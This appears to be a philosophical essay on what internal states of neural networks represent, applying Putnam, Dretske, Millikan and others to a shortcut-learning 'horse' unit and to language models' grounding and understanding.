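PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes a version of Putnam's argument in which "cat" applies to cherries. Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is a certain way independently of our theories, so that even an ideal theory could be false. He didn't believe that reference is really so indeterminate.

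A natural reply is that causal links fix reference. People learned the name "Alba" from encounters with Alba, and Bruno played no part in them. Putnam responded that a causal theory of reference is only more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. David Lewis rejects this response in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) because the reply requires the causal links themselves to exist, rather than a sentence about causes to come out true, and the links exist however we interpret the word "cause".

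Resemblance can't replace those links. Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, notes that a line could look like Winston Churchill without representing him, and that his printed name represents him though it looks nothing like him. For Othello-GPT, Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probe directions for the 64 squares in two dimensions and found an arrangement much like the board. But a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, so the layout alone allows eight ways of matching directions to squares. To choose among them, we have to look at which moves affect which directions. Beckmann and Queloz also didn't test whether the network uses the layout.

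Lewis's answer rules out the swap of Alba and Bruno, but an internal state has many causes, and a theory of content also has to explain which of them the state represents. When a camera photographs a horse, for example, the horse's shape, the light, the pixels and any tag added later all help cause the network's resulting state.

### Four accounts of one "horse" unit

Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal activity, such as a unit or a direction, and the content is what that activity represents. Two researchers can agree completely about the vehicle but disagree about its content.

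In an earlier experiment, source tags on horse pictures misled a classifier. Suppose that every horse picture in a network's training data has a tag, that no other picture does, and that one unit responds only to tags. The network outputs "horse" when the unit is active, and it labels all the training pictures correctly. If we then paste a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the network labels the car "horse". That label is wrong because people have decided what "horse" means. Whether the unit's activity is also wrong depends on what the unit represents.

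One account relies on correlation. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is the case if the state's occurrence guarantees it. If $r$ is the unit's activity, then in the training pictures

$$P(\text{horse} \mid r) = P(\text{tag} \mid r) = 1.$$

The unit's activity guarantees both a tag and a horse when the two always appear together, so it carries information about both. Once we include the Ferrari image, which has a tag but no horse, the activity guarantees only a tag. The unit then represents tags, and its response to the Ferrari is not a mistake. Dretske tried to make room for mistakes by considering only the period in which a system learns. But tags and horses were perfectly correlated in that period, so the correlation doesn't determine which one the unit represents.

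Another account appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump blood because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. Ruth Millikan and others explain what a state represents in a similar way. If a state has the function of representing horses, activating it for a car is an error. On Millikan's version, a state represents what had to be true for the rest of the system to succeed when it used the state. The output layer's answer of "horse" was correct only when there was a horse, so the unit represents horses and misrepresents the Ferrari. A critic could object that the unit's function is to detect a tag, since it was detecting one every time it helped. Philosophers similarly dispute whether a frog's visual system represents flies or just small dark moving things.

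A state's role in inference could also determine its content. Understanding "bachelor" would then mean connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". The tag unit leads only to the label "horse", so its role is too limited to settle whether it represents horses, tags or anything else. If later layers also used it to infer that the picture contains an animal with hooves, its role would be more like that of a horse concept, even if it responded only to tags.

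On the last account, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Beckmann and Queloz describe recent proposals on which a state represents something only if it helps cause reliable behavior toward that thing and explains the system's success. The tag unit affects the output, but the network would fail to recognize a horse if someone cut the tag out of the picture. The network responds reliably to tags, so the unit most plausibly represents them. Someone could still argue that it represents horses, because explaining why relying on the tags gave correct labels requires mentioning that they accompanied horses.

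| What fixes content | What the tag unit represents | Is its response to the Ferrari an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, including new pictures | tags | no |
| Correlation in training only | undecided between horses and tags | undecided |
| Function acquired through selection (Millikan's version) | horses | yes |
| Role in inference | too little to say | undecided |
| Use by the system | probably tags | probably not |

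Interventions on the unit could show how the network uses it, but they couldn't settle this dispute. Even someone who knew every weight in the network, its whole training history and its response to every picture would have to choose a theory of content before deciding whether a response from the unit was a mistake.

### Models that learn from text

The same problem is harder for language models, because many learn mostly or entirely from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes Harnad's view that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded, because much of what words mean comes from experience of the world.

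Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages. It could manage small talk, but not an urgent request for help fighting off a bear. Language models can now give sensible advice in emergencies that no training text described exactly, so the example is no longer good evidence of a practical limit. The argument in principle doesn't depend on the example, though, because text alone leaves what words refer to as open as it was in the case of Alba and Bruno.

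Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a model's states can have meaning through their roles relative to one another, even if they don't refer to anything outside the model. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly allows that meanings can be grounded in other symbols. This explains how a model could grasp that a bachelor is unmarried. It doesn't answer Putnam, because reshuffling which objects the states refer to preserves every inference. Defenders of this view can accept that, since they don't think all meaning requires reference.

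Mollo and Millière also try to explain how internal states can refer to things in the world. Harnad raised the grounding problem for programs that manipulate symbols, and their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) addresses it for the lists of numbers in neural networks. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Mollo and Millière treat training as a form of selection that can give internal states the function of representing things in the world, and so make errors possible.

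Models trained on text raise the same difficulty as the tag unit. Their training rewards them for predicting words, so a critic could say that their states have the function of tracking words about horses rather than horses. One could reply that the words depend on horses, and that tracking horses often helps to predict them. This reply is more convincing for a state that supports many different predictions about horses than for one that only completes familiar phrases. Models that also learn from images have a more direct connection to horses, but the tag example shows that images don't remove the difficulty.

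Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, attributes functional concept proxies, rather than concepts, to current networks. A proxy functions as a concept in some set of tasks $T$ but fails to in at least one task outside $T$. The tag unit would be a proxy for "horse" for labelling the original pictures, and the Ferrari example shows that it is only a proxy. Boge deliberately sets a low standard. He thinks that even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, whereas networks can develop proxies themselves.

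Boge also holds that real concepts combine with other concepts and become richer as they connect to new ones. He draws on a proposal that having a concept of one color requires at least a contrasting color and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colors. Network A has this structure, with number on one axis and dots or fingers on the other, while network B doesn't. However, the proposal attributes concepts to a system whenever they best explain its behavior, so network B might also qualify if it behaved flexibly enough.

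Boge also worries about the opposite of a shortcut. A network may succeed by using real patterns for which people have no concept. It would then predict things we don't understand, and asking whether it has our concept would be the wrong test.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge direction does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, or tracks a changing situation, such as an Othello board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, and their main example of it is the network that learned modular addition.

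A model can reach the highest tier in one task and rely on memorized phrases in another. It can also combine good and bad methods in a single answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words like "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

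In one experiment, researchers partly separated a model's recitation from its more general methods by identifying weights that affect its performance on many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied text. So a model that recites some answers may still have general methods for others.

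Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles learned in training from principles a model works out for a new problem. They report that the second kind is usually harder for language models, as the ARC puzzles showed, though newer models solve most of the public puzzles.

### Does understanding require a unified representation?

Suppose we discover that a network has no unified representation of a concept. To conclude that it doesn't understand the concept, we have to assume that understanding requires such a representation.

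Unificationist accounts of understanding give that assumption some support. On these accounts, someone who understands a subject sees how a few principles explain many facts, while someone who has memorized the facts separately does not. This fits the network that learned modular addition, which failed on new sums while it relied on memorized ones.

A unified view of a subject doesn't have to be stored in a single internal state. A physicist can use one law to explain both tides and orbits even if her brain stores that law in several places. In the Othello network with two matching copies of the board, each copy connects the facts about its own game. Researchers could test whether learning something about one board carries over to the other. If it didn't, the network would lack a connection between the games.

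Ability accounts count more directly against the inference. On these accounts, understanding something means being able to draw the right conclusions about it, handle new cases and predict what would happen if things were different. A network with separate mechanisms for different contexts would understand a concept if together they gave it these abilities. Block's machine is a problem for the simplest version of this view, because it could answer any question about a concept. An ability theorist can reply that the abilities must be the system's own, not a record of its programmers' answers. This restricts how the system can work inside but doesn't require one representation for each concept.

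Human concepts are another reason to doubt that understanding requires a single, stable internal representation. People recognize a dog by its shape, its bark or the way it moves, but they may not be able to give a definition that covers every dog. They also rely on mental shortcuts, some of which conflict, and their neural codes may drift as those of mice do. If understanding required such a representation, we would have to examine people's brains before deciding whether they understood anything, and we might have to conclude that many of them didn't.

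Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think that people, unlike language models, can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler explanation. They find only scattered signs of such control in the models. Reasoning before answering helped one model on the ARC tests, and may provide some of this control.

They think the mixture of mechanisms mainly affects how far we can trust language models, because even broad success doesn't reveal which mechanisms produced it. They don't conclude that the models lack understanding. Their example is an argument of the form "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C", which they treat as valid by assuming that there are some A. Researchers found a circuit in language models that follows this logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can overwhelm it. A model is less likely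 to accept an argument of this form about apples, "vegetations" and institutions than a similar one about apples and fruit. A network can therefore contain a mechanism that implements a principle correctly and still give an answer that violates it.
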